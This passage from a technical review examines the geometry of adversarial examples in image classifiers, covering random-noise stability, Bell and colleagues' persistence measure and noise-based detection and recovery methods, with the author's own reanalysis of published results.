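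Their theorem for linear classifiers bounds the error in this estimate. With high probability, the true length lies between √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ times m√(n/k), where ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on k and the permitted chance of failure but not on n. For k of at least 250 and a failure parameter of 0.05, ζ₁ and ζ₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.3. For k = 1, the same formulas give a range of 0.3 to 33 times m√n, because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary.

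Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images for each. They divided the measured length by the predicted one, so a perfect prediction gives 1.

| Network and dataset | k = n/4 | k = n/36 | k = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
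| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The averages are very close to 1, and the scatter between images (the ± figures) is small on ImageNet, which strongly supports the semi-random formula. But the smallest subspaces had about 8 dimensions on MNIST, 31 on CIFAR-10 and 1,500 on ImageNet, so the measurements don't cover single random directions, which are the closest equivalent of a noise probe. For single random directions, Fawzi and colleagues show only one example, a photograph of a cauliflower that VGG-F labelled an artichoke after each kind of change. The random noise was clearly visible, while a distortion from a ten-dimensional subspace was much fainter.

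They also built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with one dimension for about every 228 pixel values. Adding a faint mixture of these words to a photograph made a network label it a pineapple. The theorem does not strictly apply because the subspace was not random, but the example shows how easily an attacker can use an arbitrary set of patterns.

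*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) later found the same dependence on k/n. The success of attacks restricted to a subspace depended on the product of the permitted distortion size and (k/n)^(1/q). For Euclidean length, q is 2, which gives the square root again.

### How flat the boundary must be

Fawzi and colleagues also extended the formula to curved boundaries. To measure curvature, they take each point on the boundary between two classes and find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and stays on one side of it. They do this for both sides. R is the smallest of these radii, and it is infinite for a flat boundary.

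Their condition requires R to be at least 5ζ₂mn/k for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter. The formula m√(n/k) then still holds, but with its lower bound multiplied by 0.875 and its upper bound by 1.45. Corners where several classes meet are infinitely sharp, but they do not violate the condition because it applies to each pair of classes separately.

This is extremely hard to satisfy for a single random direction. In the worked example, R would have to be at least 770 even without the factor ζ₂, but the cube of permitted images measures only 55 from corner to corner.

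Such slight curvature matters because noise of length ℓ moves the image sideways by almost ℓ, and over that distance a sphere of radius R curves away from a flat plane by about ℓ²/(2R). At a noise length of 5.3, this gap equals the adversarial image's depth of 0.05 when R is about 280. If the boundary curves around the image with that radius, stability is 50%, compared with 70% for a flat boundary. With a radius of 100, stability is 17%. If the boundary curves the other way, stability rises.

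This calculation assumes that the boundary bends equally in all directions. Random noise spreads over all of them, so a sharp bend in only a few has much less effect. Fawzi and colleagues' condition is sufficient for their formula but not necessary, and a real boundary could violate it badly and still behave almost like a flat one.

R is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices instead of measuring it. Each slice contained the direction to the nearest boundary and one random direction. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where classes met. When they used the curvature of these slices in place of the true value, the condition held even for k = n/1,000. This is encouraging, but a random slice shows typical curvature and can easily miss the sharpest bend.

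Franceschi and colleagues use a weaker condition. The boundary must lie between two parallel planes only within the range of the noise, and it need not be smooth. This suits the many networks whose boundaries consist of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Their predictions for uniform noise closely matched measurements on VGG-19.

### Why sampling misses nearby adversarial images

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, asked how a classifier can withstand heavy random noise and yet fail under tiny chosen distortions. In their first theorem, the noise comes from a ball of radius r around an image at depth m behind a flat boundary. The chance that a noisy copy crosses the boundary is at most

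½(1 − m²/r²)^(n/2).

With m = 0.05, r = 0.5 and n = 3,072, the bound is about one in ten million. It shrinks exponentially as n grows, so Sutton and colleagues conclude that finding adversarial images by random sampling takes exponentially many samples. They apply this conclusion to defences that rely on random noise.

The conclusion holds only if the noise keeps the same length as n grows. The length r of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ grows roughly as σ√n, so the bound approaches ½exp(−m²/(2σ²)), which does not depend on n. Sutton and colleagues mention this growth, but their warning is too broad for defences that use Gaussian noise with a fixed σ.

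Their next theorems show that the same model can be both highly accurate and widely vulnerable. Each class occupies a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 2a apart, and the classifier divides them with a flat plane halfway between. The balls overlap heavily when a is small, but in high dimensions nearly all the points in a ball lie close to the slice through its centre parallel to the plane, so they are about a from the boundary. For evenly spread points with a = 0.05 and n = 3,072, accuracy is at least 98.9%, yet a distortion slightly longer than 0.05 makes the classifier mislabel most of them.

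As the dimension n grows, the chance that random noise of a fixed length changes an image's label goes to zero, while the gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary. A single distortion also changes the label of most images in a class if it pushes an image far enough past the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues prove similar results for uneven boundaries whose slope relative to some plane is limited. The limit is strict for long noise. When the noise is ten times as long as the image's depth, their exponential bound is useful only if the slope stays below about one tenth.

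The contrast between random and chosen distortions disappears if there is no gap between the classes. Sutton and colleagues model this with two halves of one ball that touch along their flat faces. Most points then lie within about 1/√n of the boundary. Noise of a fixed length also moves points towards the boundary by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the ratio m/σ no longer grows with dimension. For noise of radius 1, the half-space model predicts that about a quarter of the noisy copies change label, however large n is. A small but fixed gap between the classes therefore explains why random noise seldom finds adversarial images in this model.

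### Tests on real images

For CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. Their attack moved each image along the gradient and recorded the shortest of 256 step lengths that changed the label. They gave each vulnerable image 2,000 random distortions, without clamping the results, and counted the image as sensitive to noise if any of them changed its label. In the median result for neighbouring classes, 0.17% of test images were sensitive to noise twice as long as the attack, 2.6% to noise five times as long, and 41% to noise ten times as long. On ImageNet, with noise ten times as long as the attack, 2.5% were sensitive for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG-19.

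These low rates fit the general argument, but the CIFAR-10 rate for noise at ten times the attack's distance is much higher than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce. In the worked example, which has the same proportions, one probe in 65 million changes the label. At that rate, with 2,000 probes per image, only about one image in 30,000 should have been sensitive.

For one photograph of a cat, the attack needed a distortion of length 1.94 to change the label, while 4.15% of random distortions of length 19.4 changed it. The half-space formula converts that share to a distance of only 0.61 from the image to the boundary, so the boundary was probably closer than 1.94. The attack tried only one direction per image and could easily have missed a shorter route, although a boundary that curves towards the image would also let more random distortions change the label.

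The lower rates on ImageNet match the model's prediction for larger images, but the ImageNet networks also differed in design and number of classes. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial images become easier to make as the number of dimensions grows, but did not determine whether geometry or network architecture is the main cause.

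### Training with noise

If random noise rarely reaches the nearby boundary, adding it during training should do little to move that boundary. Sutton and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Each time they used a training image, they added a new random number, drawn uniformly between −a and a, to each pixel value. The averages below, calculated from their results, are for test images without noise.

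| a | Typical noise length | Accuracy | Correctly classified images open to attack | Mean length of successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 0 | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1 | 32 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Noise drawn from a ball gave similar results. Sutton and colleagues conclude that training with noise hardly reduces vulnerability and that strong noise lowers accuracy a lot. They say even the longer attacks at a = 1 may be misleading, because a less accurate network misclassifies more of the images near its boundary before any attack, and those images are left out of the average.

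Successful attacks became much shorter with the lightest training noise than with none, which is harder to explain. The boundary may have moved closer. Alternatively, since the attack followed only one gradient direction, training with noise could have made that direction a better guide to the nearest boundary without moving the boundary.

In the half-space model, a network can classify 99% of noisy copies correctly with a boundary only 2.3σ from the image, so this accuracy implies little protection against adversarial perturbations. Noise with a = 1 has σ of about 0.58, so a distance of 1.3 would be enough, although the noise vector has length 32.

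## Persistence as a measure of stability

An image's stability varies with the noise scale σ, so the percentage of probes that keep the label means little without the σ used. Bell and colleagues instead fixed the percentage that must keep the label and looked for the largest σ at which the image still meets it. This σ is the image's persistence. They found that, for large networks, adversarial images have much lower persistence than ordinary ones.

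### The definition

Bell and colleagues call a point x (γ, σ)-stable if

P[C(x′) = C(x)] ≥ γ,

where C(x) is the classifier's label for x, and x′ is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. The γ-persistence of x is the largest value σ* for which x is (γ, σ)-stable at every σ below σ*. An image with a 0.7-persistence of 0.2 keeps its label in at least 70% of probes at every noise scale up to 0.2.

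This definition uses neither the correct label nor any rival class, so the same procedure works for original and adversarial images.

A stricter measure is depth, the radius of the largest ball around x that contains no other label. One thin spike of another class can shrink the depth to almost nothing. The spike barely affects persistence because hardly any probes land in it. Bell and colleagues count this as an advantage, since persistence can be measured without searching for rare exceptions and still reflects the broad shape of the region. The drawback is that persistence can miss these exceptions, which are exactly what an attacker looks for.

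### Why 70%

For a flat boundary at depth m, the stability formula Φ(m/σ) gives a persistence of m/Φ⁻¹(γ). The formula also shows how γ affects the precision of the estimate, and the table below gives the result for 100 probes at one noise scale.

| γ | Persistence | Standard error of the share | Resulting error in persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.9m | 0.049 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.9m | 0.046 | 25% |
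| 0.8 | 1.2m | 0.040 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.78m | 0.030 | 13% |
| 0.95 | 0.61m | 0.022 | 13% |

If the true share is 70%, 100 probes will usually give an estimate between 61% and 79%. Stability falls so slowly as σ grows that a small error in the share becomes a large error in σ. With 1,000 probes, the error in persistence drops to about 8%.

Bell and colleagues used γ = 0.7 in nearly all their experiments and call the choice arbitrary. They wanted γ high enough that some σ would always push the share of probes that keep their label clearly below it. With a flat boundary, γ must exceed one half, because the share never falls that low. They also wanted γ well below 1, since label changes become too rare to count near 1. A hundred probes can rule out only change rates above about 3%, and ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 probes.

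Both reasons are sound, but neither requires γ to be exactly 0.7. For a flat boundary, γ = 0.9 would have made each estimate about twice as precise for the same number of probes. Where a boundary curves around the image, the share of probes that keep the image's label falls faster as σ grows, and the estimates have smaller errors at any γ.

### The search

Bell and colleagues estimate persistence by bisection, using what they call the bracketing algorithm. It starts with a lower limit of σ = 0.5 and an upper limit of σ = 1.5. It halves the lower limit until at least a share γ of the probes at that σ keep the label, and doubles the upper limit until at most a share γ do. It then repeatedly halves the interval between the limits until the share at the midpoint is close enough to γ, and returns the midpoint.

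Sampling error can make the search discard the half of the interval that contains the answer, for example when an unstable midpoint looks stable by chance. The search cannot go back, so more steps do not correct the error, but more probes at each step make it less likely.

The search can also return a different σ from the one in the definition, which is the first σ at which the share drops below γ. Bisection finds some σ at which the share crosses γ. The two agree if the region is star-shaped around the image, meaning that the straight line from the image to any point with the same label stays inside the region. Noise that keeps the label then still keeps it when scaled down, so the share never rises as σ grows. In other regions the share may fall and recover. If 70% of probes keep the label at σ = 0.5, the algorithm searches only above 0.5 and would miss an earlier dip.

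Bell's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, includes both this algorithm and another version, and describes each as the code used for the experiments. The other version bisects on the variance of the noise, σ², and returns it. It also keeps doubling its upper limit until the share falls to half of γ, or 35%, which never happens for a classifier with two classes and a flat boundary. The published persistences could therefore be values of σ or of σ². The difference is large for small values; for example, a variance of 0.01 is a standard deviation of 0.1.

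### Handwritten digits

Bell and colleagues began their MNIST work with one image of a 1 and a small network with two hidden layers, of 100 and 20 units. They used the iterative gradient sign method to turn the image into nine adversarial images, one for each other digit. Around each image they made 1,000 probes at each of 100 noise scales between 0 and 1.6. The original kept its label under strong noise, while all nine adversarial images lost theirs quickly as the noise increased, though at different rates.

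They then attacked 200 images in the same way, producing nine adversarial images from each, and compared these 1,800 images with 1,800 natural (unaltered) images drawn separately at random. The adversarial images tended to have much lower 0.7-persistence. The effective sample of adversarial images is smaller than 1,800 because each set of nine came from the same digit.

Next they repeated part of the 2013 study by Szegedy and colleagues with networks of increasing complexity. For each network they measured 300 natural images and 300 adversarial images from the L-BFGS attack. FC10-4, FC10-2 and FC10-0 have no hidden layer, so they are essentially linear classifiers. Their names give the strength of the penalty on large weights, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁰ = 1. The two networks below them in the table have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each. The networks whose names begin with C have four convolutional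 layers, and the number in the name gives the channels in each layer.

| Network | Test accuracy | Average distortion | Persistence, natural | Persistence, adversarial | Adversarial ÷ natural | Ratio if the figures are variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10-4 | 92.1% | 0.123 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| FC10-2 | 90.8% | 0.178 | 1.37 | 4.25 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| FC10-0 | 86.9% | 0.278 | 1.92 | 12.22 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
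| FC100-100-10 | 97.3% | 0.086 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| FC200-200-10 | 97.6% | 0.087 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| C-2 | 95.9% | 0.09 | 3.33 | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C-4 | 97.4% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.027 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| C-16 | 98.9% | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.099 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| C-64 | 99.0% | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.087 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| C-512 | 99.2% | 0.10 | 0.793 | 0.093 | 0.12 | 0.34 |

The distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, so it is on the same scale as σ. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

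In the linear classifiers, adversarial images are more persistent than natural ones, by a factor of 6.4 for FC10-0. In the networks with two hidden layers, the two kinds of image are nearly equally persistent. In the larger convolutional networks, natural images are five to ten times more persistent than adversarial ones, with a ratio of 8.5 for C-512.

Bell and colleagues attribute the reversal to the size of the distortions and the shape of the boundary. A simple, heavily penalised network is so hard to fool that the attack has to change the image a great deal, and the resulting image is often more stable than a natural one. They suggest that networks with more parameters have more sharply curved boundaries, and that smaller distortions are enough to fool them.

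The linear classifiers show that the stopping point of the attack matters at least as much. Their boundaries are flat, so an attack that stopped at the boundary would produce images with a persistence close to zero. These images lie far beyond it. Bell writes that the network assigns images from the L-BFGS attack to the wrong class with high confidence. A strong penalty on weights makes the scores change slowly across pixel space, so the attack must move an image far past the boundary to reach that confidence. In the half-space model, 72% of the distortion for FC10-0 is on the wrong side of the boundary if the figures are variances, and 86% if they are standard deviations.

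The same reasoning weakens the case for curvature in the convolutional networks. A flat boundary would also produce C-512's ratio if the distortion crossed it three quarters of the way along, or nine tenths if the figures are standard deviations. If scores rose steeply just past the boundary, the attack could reach high confidence and stop there.

The persistence of 3.33 for natural images under C-2 is four times the next highest value among the convolutional networks. A few images may dominate the average, so medians would have been safer. If a network gives one label to more than 70% of pure static, images with that label can keep it under noise of any strength, and their persistence has no upper limit. A linear classifier cannot do this with unclamped noise, because the boundary between any two labels is flat, so neither label can cover more than half of extremely noisy probes.

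### Photographs

For ImageNet, Bell and colleagues used two pre-trained networks, AlexNet and VGG16. They attacked images of goldfinches, targeting 28 randomly chosen wrong classes, and measured the successful adversarial images and their originals. Of the six attacks they used, the ones that succeeded most often were the basic iterative method (BIM), projected gradient descent and a version of BIM with momentum, in which each step partly continues in the direction of earlier ones.

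| Network and attack | Average distortion | Persistence, original | Persistence, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, all attacks | 0.0194 | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| AlexNet, BIM | 0.0188 | 0.0162 | 0.0050 |
| AlexNet, momentum | 0.0240 | 0.0159 | 0.0053 |
| VGG16, all attacks | 0.0154 | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |
| VGG16, BIM | 0.0181 | 0.0145 | 0.0012 |
| VGG16, momentum | 0.0238 | 0.0149 | 0.0018 |

The average persistence of the original images is 3.2 times that of the adversarial images on AlexNet and 13 times on VGG16. If the reported figures are variances, the corresponding ratios of σ are 1.8 and 3.6. Adversarial images made with projected gradient descent had the same average persistence as those made with BIM, to the last printed digit.

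The attack with momentum made longer distortions, and its adversarial images were more persistent on both networks, most clearly on VGG16. This is consistent with the longer distortions moving the images further past the boundary. All the images in the table come from one of 1,000 classes, so the exact factors may not hold for other photographs.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) takes the same view of adversarial images but tests it by covering parts of the picture instead of adding noise. It explains the images' greater sensitivity by their closeness to decision boundaries. This explanation relies on how deep an image lies within its region and doesn't require the region to have a special shape.

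### Standard deviations or variances

The ImageNet figures look too small to be values of σ. Bell and colleagues varied σ from 0 to 2 in a separate experiment with one goldfinch image, and 0.0146 is less than 1% of that range. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a σ of 0.0146 is 3.7 levels out of 255, which is barely visible. VGG16 would give a different label to 30% of probes at that noise level, yet Tabacof and Valle found that OverFeat, an older network, kept the labels of original photographs very reliably under noise up to three times as strong. If 0.0146 is a variance, σ is 0.12, or 31 levels, which is far more believable.

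The MNIST table allows another check. If a distortion runs straight across a flat boundary, the depths of the original and adversarial images add up to the length of the distortion, so their persistences should add up to a fixed multiple of that length. For the five networks without convolutional layers, the square roots of the two published persistences add up to between 17.6 and 18.4 times the average distortion, while the published persistences themselves add up to between 14 and 51 times the average distortion.

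Such a close match across five networks is unlikely to be a coincidence. A single boundary would give a multiple of 53; the observed value is lower, probably because some of the other eight classes have boundaries nearer than the one the attack crossed. The tables therefore probably list variances, although Bell and colleagues define persistence as a standard deviation. The order of natural and adversarial images is the same either way, but converting to standard deviations reduces the factors between them to their square roots. The converted values are approximate because the square root of an average is not the average of the square roots.

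### The drop at the boundary

An adversarial image could have low persistence because it lies close to the boundary of its region or because of the region's shape. To distinguish these explanations, Bell and colleagues measured 0.7-persistence at points along the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial version that VGG16 labels an indigo bunting. Persistence fell sharply almost exactly where the label changed. They infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

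A flat boundary would give a different curve. If the line meets the boundary at an angle θ, a point at distance t from the crossing has a depth of t sin θ on either side, and its persistence is 1.9 times that depth. Persistence would therefore fall steadily to zero at the boundary and then rise at the same rate, forming a symmetrical V. A single flat boundary cannot produce a curve that stays high until the crossing and low after it, whatever the angle.

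A corner produces such a curve. Suppose two flat boundaries meet at a right angle, with the wrong label inside the corner and the original label everywhere else. Only the part of the noise in the plane perpendicular to the edge where they meet affects the label. For a point on that edge, a quarter of the probes land inside the corner. For a point just outside the corner, on the line that bisects it, at most a quarter of the probes land inside at any noise scale, so these two boundaries never bring its stability down to 70%. A point just inside, 0.05 from both boundaries, has a persistence of only 0.051, compared with 0.095 for a point at that depth behind a single flat boundary.

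A wider corner has the same effect as long as its angle is below 108°, because less than 30% of the noise around its edge then falls inside it. A smooth boundary that bends around the adversarial image in many directions can produce nearly the same drop. Bell and colleagues conclude that adversarial images arise inside cones or highly curved parts of the wrong class. The drop supports a mild form of this conclusion, since it shows that the wrong label takes up a minority of the directions around the crossing point. However, a right-angled corner also meets this condition and can be infinitely large.

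Two published curves track persistence in VGG16 along paths that start from an image of a goldfinch. One path ends at an image that the network labels an alligator lizard. Each curve was drawn for several values of γ, including 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In both, persistence changed mainly at the decision boundary. The choice of γ made little difference on one path but more on the other, so the researchers warned against setting it too low. Two paths are limited evidence for a claim about boundaries in general, but the ImageNet averages agree with them.

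### The angle of crossing

Bell and colleagues also measured the angle at which such lines cross the boundary. They located the crossing point to within machine precision and drew 5,000 points around it with a σ of one millionth. They attacked each of these points to obtain a second point on the other side of the boundary, then used bisection to find where the line between the two met the boundary. This gave them 5,000 points on a tiny patch of boundary. If the patch is nearly flat, these points spread least in the direction perpendicular to it, and a singular value decomposition finds that direction.

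In n dimensions, the method needs at least n − 1 independent points to determine that direction. With 5,000 points, it can work for MNIST, where n is 784, but not for full-size photographs.

Researchers plotted histograms of the angles at which lines cross the decision boundary, comparing lines between two test images with lines from a test image to an adversarial one. Both kinds of line tended to cross obliquely, but the lines to adversarial images came closer to a right angle. The researchers connected the oblique crossings with the sharp drops in persistence and suggested that slanted boundaries may contribute to adversarial vulnerability.

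The connection is doubtful because, when the boundary is flat, an oblique crossing makes both arms of the V shallower by the same amount, so it cannot make one side more persistent than the other. The difference between the two kinds of line is also unsurprising, since an attack is directed at the boundary, while a line between two test images crosses it only incidentally. In 784 dimensions, a line in a random direction would typically meet a flat boundary at about 2°.

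Later in the dissertation, Bell examines one line from a 4 to a natural 6 and another from a 4 to an adversarial 6, and describes them in a way that conflicts with the histograms. Bell writes that shallow angles appear "especially" on the way to adversarial images, but the histograms show those lines closer to perpendicular. Both could be true if these two examples are unusual. The same plots show stability at every noise scale along each line, and Bell infers sharp curvature from the contour where 70% of probes keep the label.

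### Two meanings of escape

Tabacof and Valle found that only noise much stronger than the adversarial distortion moves probes completely out of an adversarial region. Bell and colleagues found that adversarial images are unstable. These findings appear to disagree partly because the experiments used different thresholds. Complete escape means that nearly all probes have lost the adversarial label, while 0.7-persistence marks the point at which 30% have.

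The gap between these two thresholds depends on the shape of the region. The regions below are the ones used earlier to illustrate survival under noise, in 3,072 dimensions with the nearest boundary 0.05 away.

| Region | Noise length at which 30% of probes leave | Noise length at which 95% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 5.3 | never |
| Slab between parallel planes 0.1 apart | 2.7 | 44 |
| Cube with sides of 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

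An image in the slab would count as unstable in one experiment and as very hard to dislodge in the other. In the cube, the two thresholds almost coincide. Measuring both thresholds on the same image would therefore give information about the region's shape that neither gives alone, and most of the probes used to measure one can be reused for the other.

The two groups also judged the strength of adversarial images against different standards. Tabacof and Valle compared the noise with the distortion, while Bell and colleagues compared adversarial images with natural ones. The results for deep networks agree on the second comparison, since Tabacof and Valle also found in 2015 that the original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones.

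Differences in the attacks do not explain the disagreement, because they should have led to the opposite result. The 2015 images lay close to the boundary, while BIM, projected gradient descent and an L-BFGS attack that aims for high confidence usually push images farther past it. If only distance past the boundary mattered, the images of Bell and colleagues should have withstood more noise than the 2015 images.

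If the published persistences are variances, converting them to the 2015 scale largely resolves the apparent contradiction with Tabacof and Valle's results. The noise at which 30% of probes lose the adversarial label is then about 1.9 times as long as the distortion for BIM images on VGG16, 3.8 times on AlexNet and 3 times for C-512 on MNIST. This fits Tabacof and Valle's finding that many of OverFeat's adversarial images kept their label in every probe when the noise was as long as the distortion. If the persistences are standard deviations, noise one fifteenth as long as the distortion would make 30% of probes lose the label on VGG16, which would contradict that finding.

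## Whether noise restores the correct label

Noise can remove an adversarial image's wrong label without restoring the correct one. This cannot happen with two classes, because an image that leaves one must enter the other. With ten classes, a network that mistook an image of a cat for a truck may label it a frog once noise is added. Stability and persistence count any change of label, so they do not measure how often the correct label returns.

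Kurakin and colleagues measured how often attacked images return to their correct label, and called this the destruction rate. They took images that a classifier labels correctly before an attack and wrongly after it, then applied a transformation to the attacked versions. The destruction rate is the share that the classifier then labels correctly, so a change from one wrong label to another does not count.

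In the half-space model, one noisy copy of an adversarial image regains the correct label less than half the time, because more than half of all random probes behind a single flat boundary keep the wrong label. A majority vote over many copies does worse. It returns the wrong label for every image except those almost exactly on the boundary, where either label is about equally likely. In 2014, Gu and Rigazio found that noise corrected a little over a third of adversarial digits, which is within the model's limit. A method that restores most labels with noise must rely on something outside the model, such as a boundary that bends around the image.

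### A shift towards the correct class

In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) doubted that plain noise would be a good way to restore correct labels, because noise strong enough to recover many of them usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much. They instead used noise as a probe and examined the class scores that determine the label.

Suppose a network gives image x the label y. For any other class z, the difference f_z(x) − f_y(x) compares the two scores. It equals log(p_z / p_y), the log-odds of z against y, and it is negative for as long as y stays on top. Noise η changes it by

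g_{y,z}(x, η) = [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

A positive g means that the noise moved the image towards class z, even if the label is still y.

Raw shifts are hard to compare, because a network confuses some pairs of classes far more easily than others. Roth and colleagues therefore computed the mean μ_{y,z} and standard deviation s_{y,z} of the shift for each pair, using natural training images of class y. They then standardised the shift of a new image and averaged it over many draws of noise:

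ḡ_{y,z}(x) = average of (g_{y,z}(x, η) − μ_{y,z}) / s_{y,z}.

The test flags an image as adversarial if ḡ_{y,z} reaches a threshold τ_{y,z} for at least one class z. The thresholds are set on held-out images to catch as many adversarial images as possible while flagging at most about 1% of natural ones. The class z whose ḡ_{y,z} exceeds its threshold by the most also serves as a guess at the correct label.

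This test would find nothing on a linear classifier, because noise with mean zero shifts a linear score by zero on average, however close the image is to the boundary. For a smooth score, a Taylor expansion gives an average shift of about ½σ² times the sum of the second derivatives of the log-odds over all n pixel directions. The test therefore responds to how the scores curve around an image, not directly to the image's distance from the boundary.

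Roth and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). They limited the change to each pixel value to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, which were about the smallest limits at which the attack fooled the networks on nearly every image. To test an image, they drew 256 samples from each of several kinds and strengths of noise, then took a vote across the noise sources to decide whether to flag it. The table gives the results for six of the networks.

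| Network | Natural images flagged | Adversarial images flagged | Accuracy on natural images, before → after correction | Accuracy on attacked images, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 99.1% | 96.2% → 96.0% | 2.6% → 92.7% |
| 7-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 95.0% | 93.8% → 93.6% | 3.9% → 89.5% |
| 4-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 93.8% | 73.5% → 71.0% | 14.5% → 67.6% |
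| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 0.8% | 99.8% | not measured | not measured |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1.9% | 99.6% | not measured | not measured |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.3% | 99.9% | not measured | not measured |

The corrected labels in the table come from small logistic regressions rather than from the largest excess. Each predicted class has its own regression, which takes all the standardised shifts as input and returns a new label. The training data included PGD images, so images from a different attack are a fairer test. On Carlini–Wagner images, the correction raised the 7-layer network's accuracy from 3.9% to 77.9%. The detection test flagged 91.6% of these images, but its false alarm rate rose to 4.8%.

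Roth and colleagues conclude that adding noise to adversarial images does not generally restore the correct label. As they added more noise, the average probability of the correct class rose faster than that of any other class, but it never became the highest. Because this is an average, some individual images may still have recovered. The noise did shift predictions towards the correct class, and the logistic regression could detect this shift even while the most probable label was still wrong.

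They also plotted the probability of the correct class around the adversarial image, averaged over many planes through pixel space. Each plane had one axis along the adversarial distortion and the other along a random perpendicular direction. Moving to either side of the adversarial image raised the probability. The region where it stayed low was cone-shaped, so they describe the adversarial image as statistically "surrounded" by the correct class.

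This agrees with the sharp drop in persistence that Bell and colleagues found at the boundary, which also suggests that the wrong label occupies a minority of the directions there. However, the picture is less specific than the word "cone" implies. It shows average probabilities, not labels, so a shallow dip in the correct class's probability would look much like a narrow region of wrong answers. A round cone and a long wedge could also look the same in a flat slice.

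### When a vote brings the label back

Two years earlier, Cao and Gong (2017) had reported much better results from plain noise in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. They began with one MNIST image of a 0. Three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack each turned it into nine adversarial images, one for each of the other digits. Cao and Gong then drew 10,000 random points around each adversarial image, changing each pixel value by up to 0.3 in either direction within the permitted range. Around most of the adversarial images, the network labelled a majority of the points 0.

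Cao turned this observation into a classifier that draws 1,000 random points from a cube around the image, labels each one with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. Randomized smoothing, a related method, uses a similar vote to obtain robustness guarantees.

If the cube is too small, it hardly reaches the correct class from an adversarial image, and if it is too large, it takes in wrong classes around a natural image. Cao increased the permitted change r in steps of 0.01 and kept the largest value at which the vote was still at least as accurate as the ordinary network on 5,000 natural images. This procedure, which needs no adversarial images, gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Without the limits on pixel values, these correspond to standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.012. At these settings the vote had the same test accuracy as the ordinary networks, 99.4%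 on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

Of Cao's attacks, DeepFool measures recovery most directly, since any wrong label counted as a success. It fooled the ordinary networks on all 100 test images from each dataset. After the vote, 66% of the MNIST images and 80% of the CIFAR-10 images had regained the correct label. With 100 images per dataset, each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

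For the targeted attacks, Cao counted only the images that received the attacker's chosen label. An image that moved to a third class therefore counts as a failed attack, so the figures below give only an upper limit on how often the correct label was restored. They cover nine attempts on each of the 100 images.

| Targeted attack | MNIST: target label without → with the vote | CIFAR-10: target label without → with the vote |
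|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, shortest Euclidean length | 100% → 0.2% | 100% → 2.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest maximum norm | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 2.7% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 99.9% → 0.1% | 100% → 29% |
| Fast gradient sign | 38% → 11% | 72% → 50% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest pixels | 100% → 19.1% | 100% → 6.3% |
| Saliency map, few pixels | 100% → 53% | 100% → 78% |

Images from the attacks that find the smallest distortions lose their adversarial labels most often under noise. Cao attributes this to the images' closeness to the decision boundary. The two attacks in the middle of the table fit that explanation on CIFAR-10. The iterative attack moves each pixel value by 1/256, or about 0.004, per step, and its total distortion averaged only 0.008, so a single step could carry an image well past the boundary. On MNIST the distortion averaged 0.18, so an extra step made little difference.

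However, closeness to the boundary cannot by itself produce these recoveries. If an adversarial image lay behind a single flat boundary, the correct label would receive at most about half of the votes, but it received 80% of them for DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

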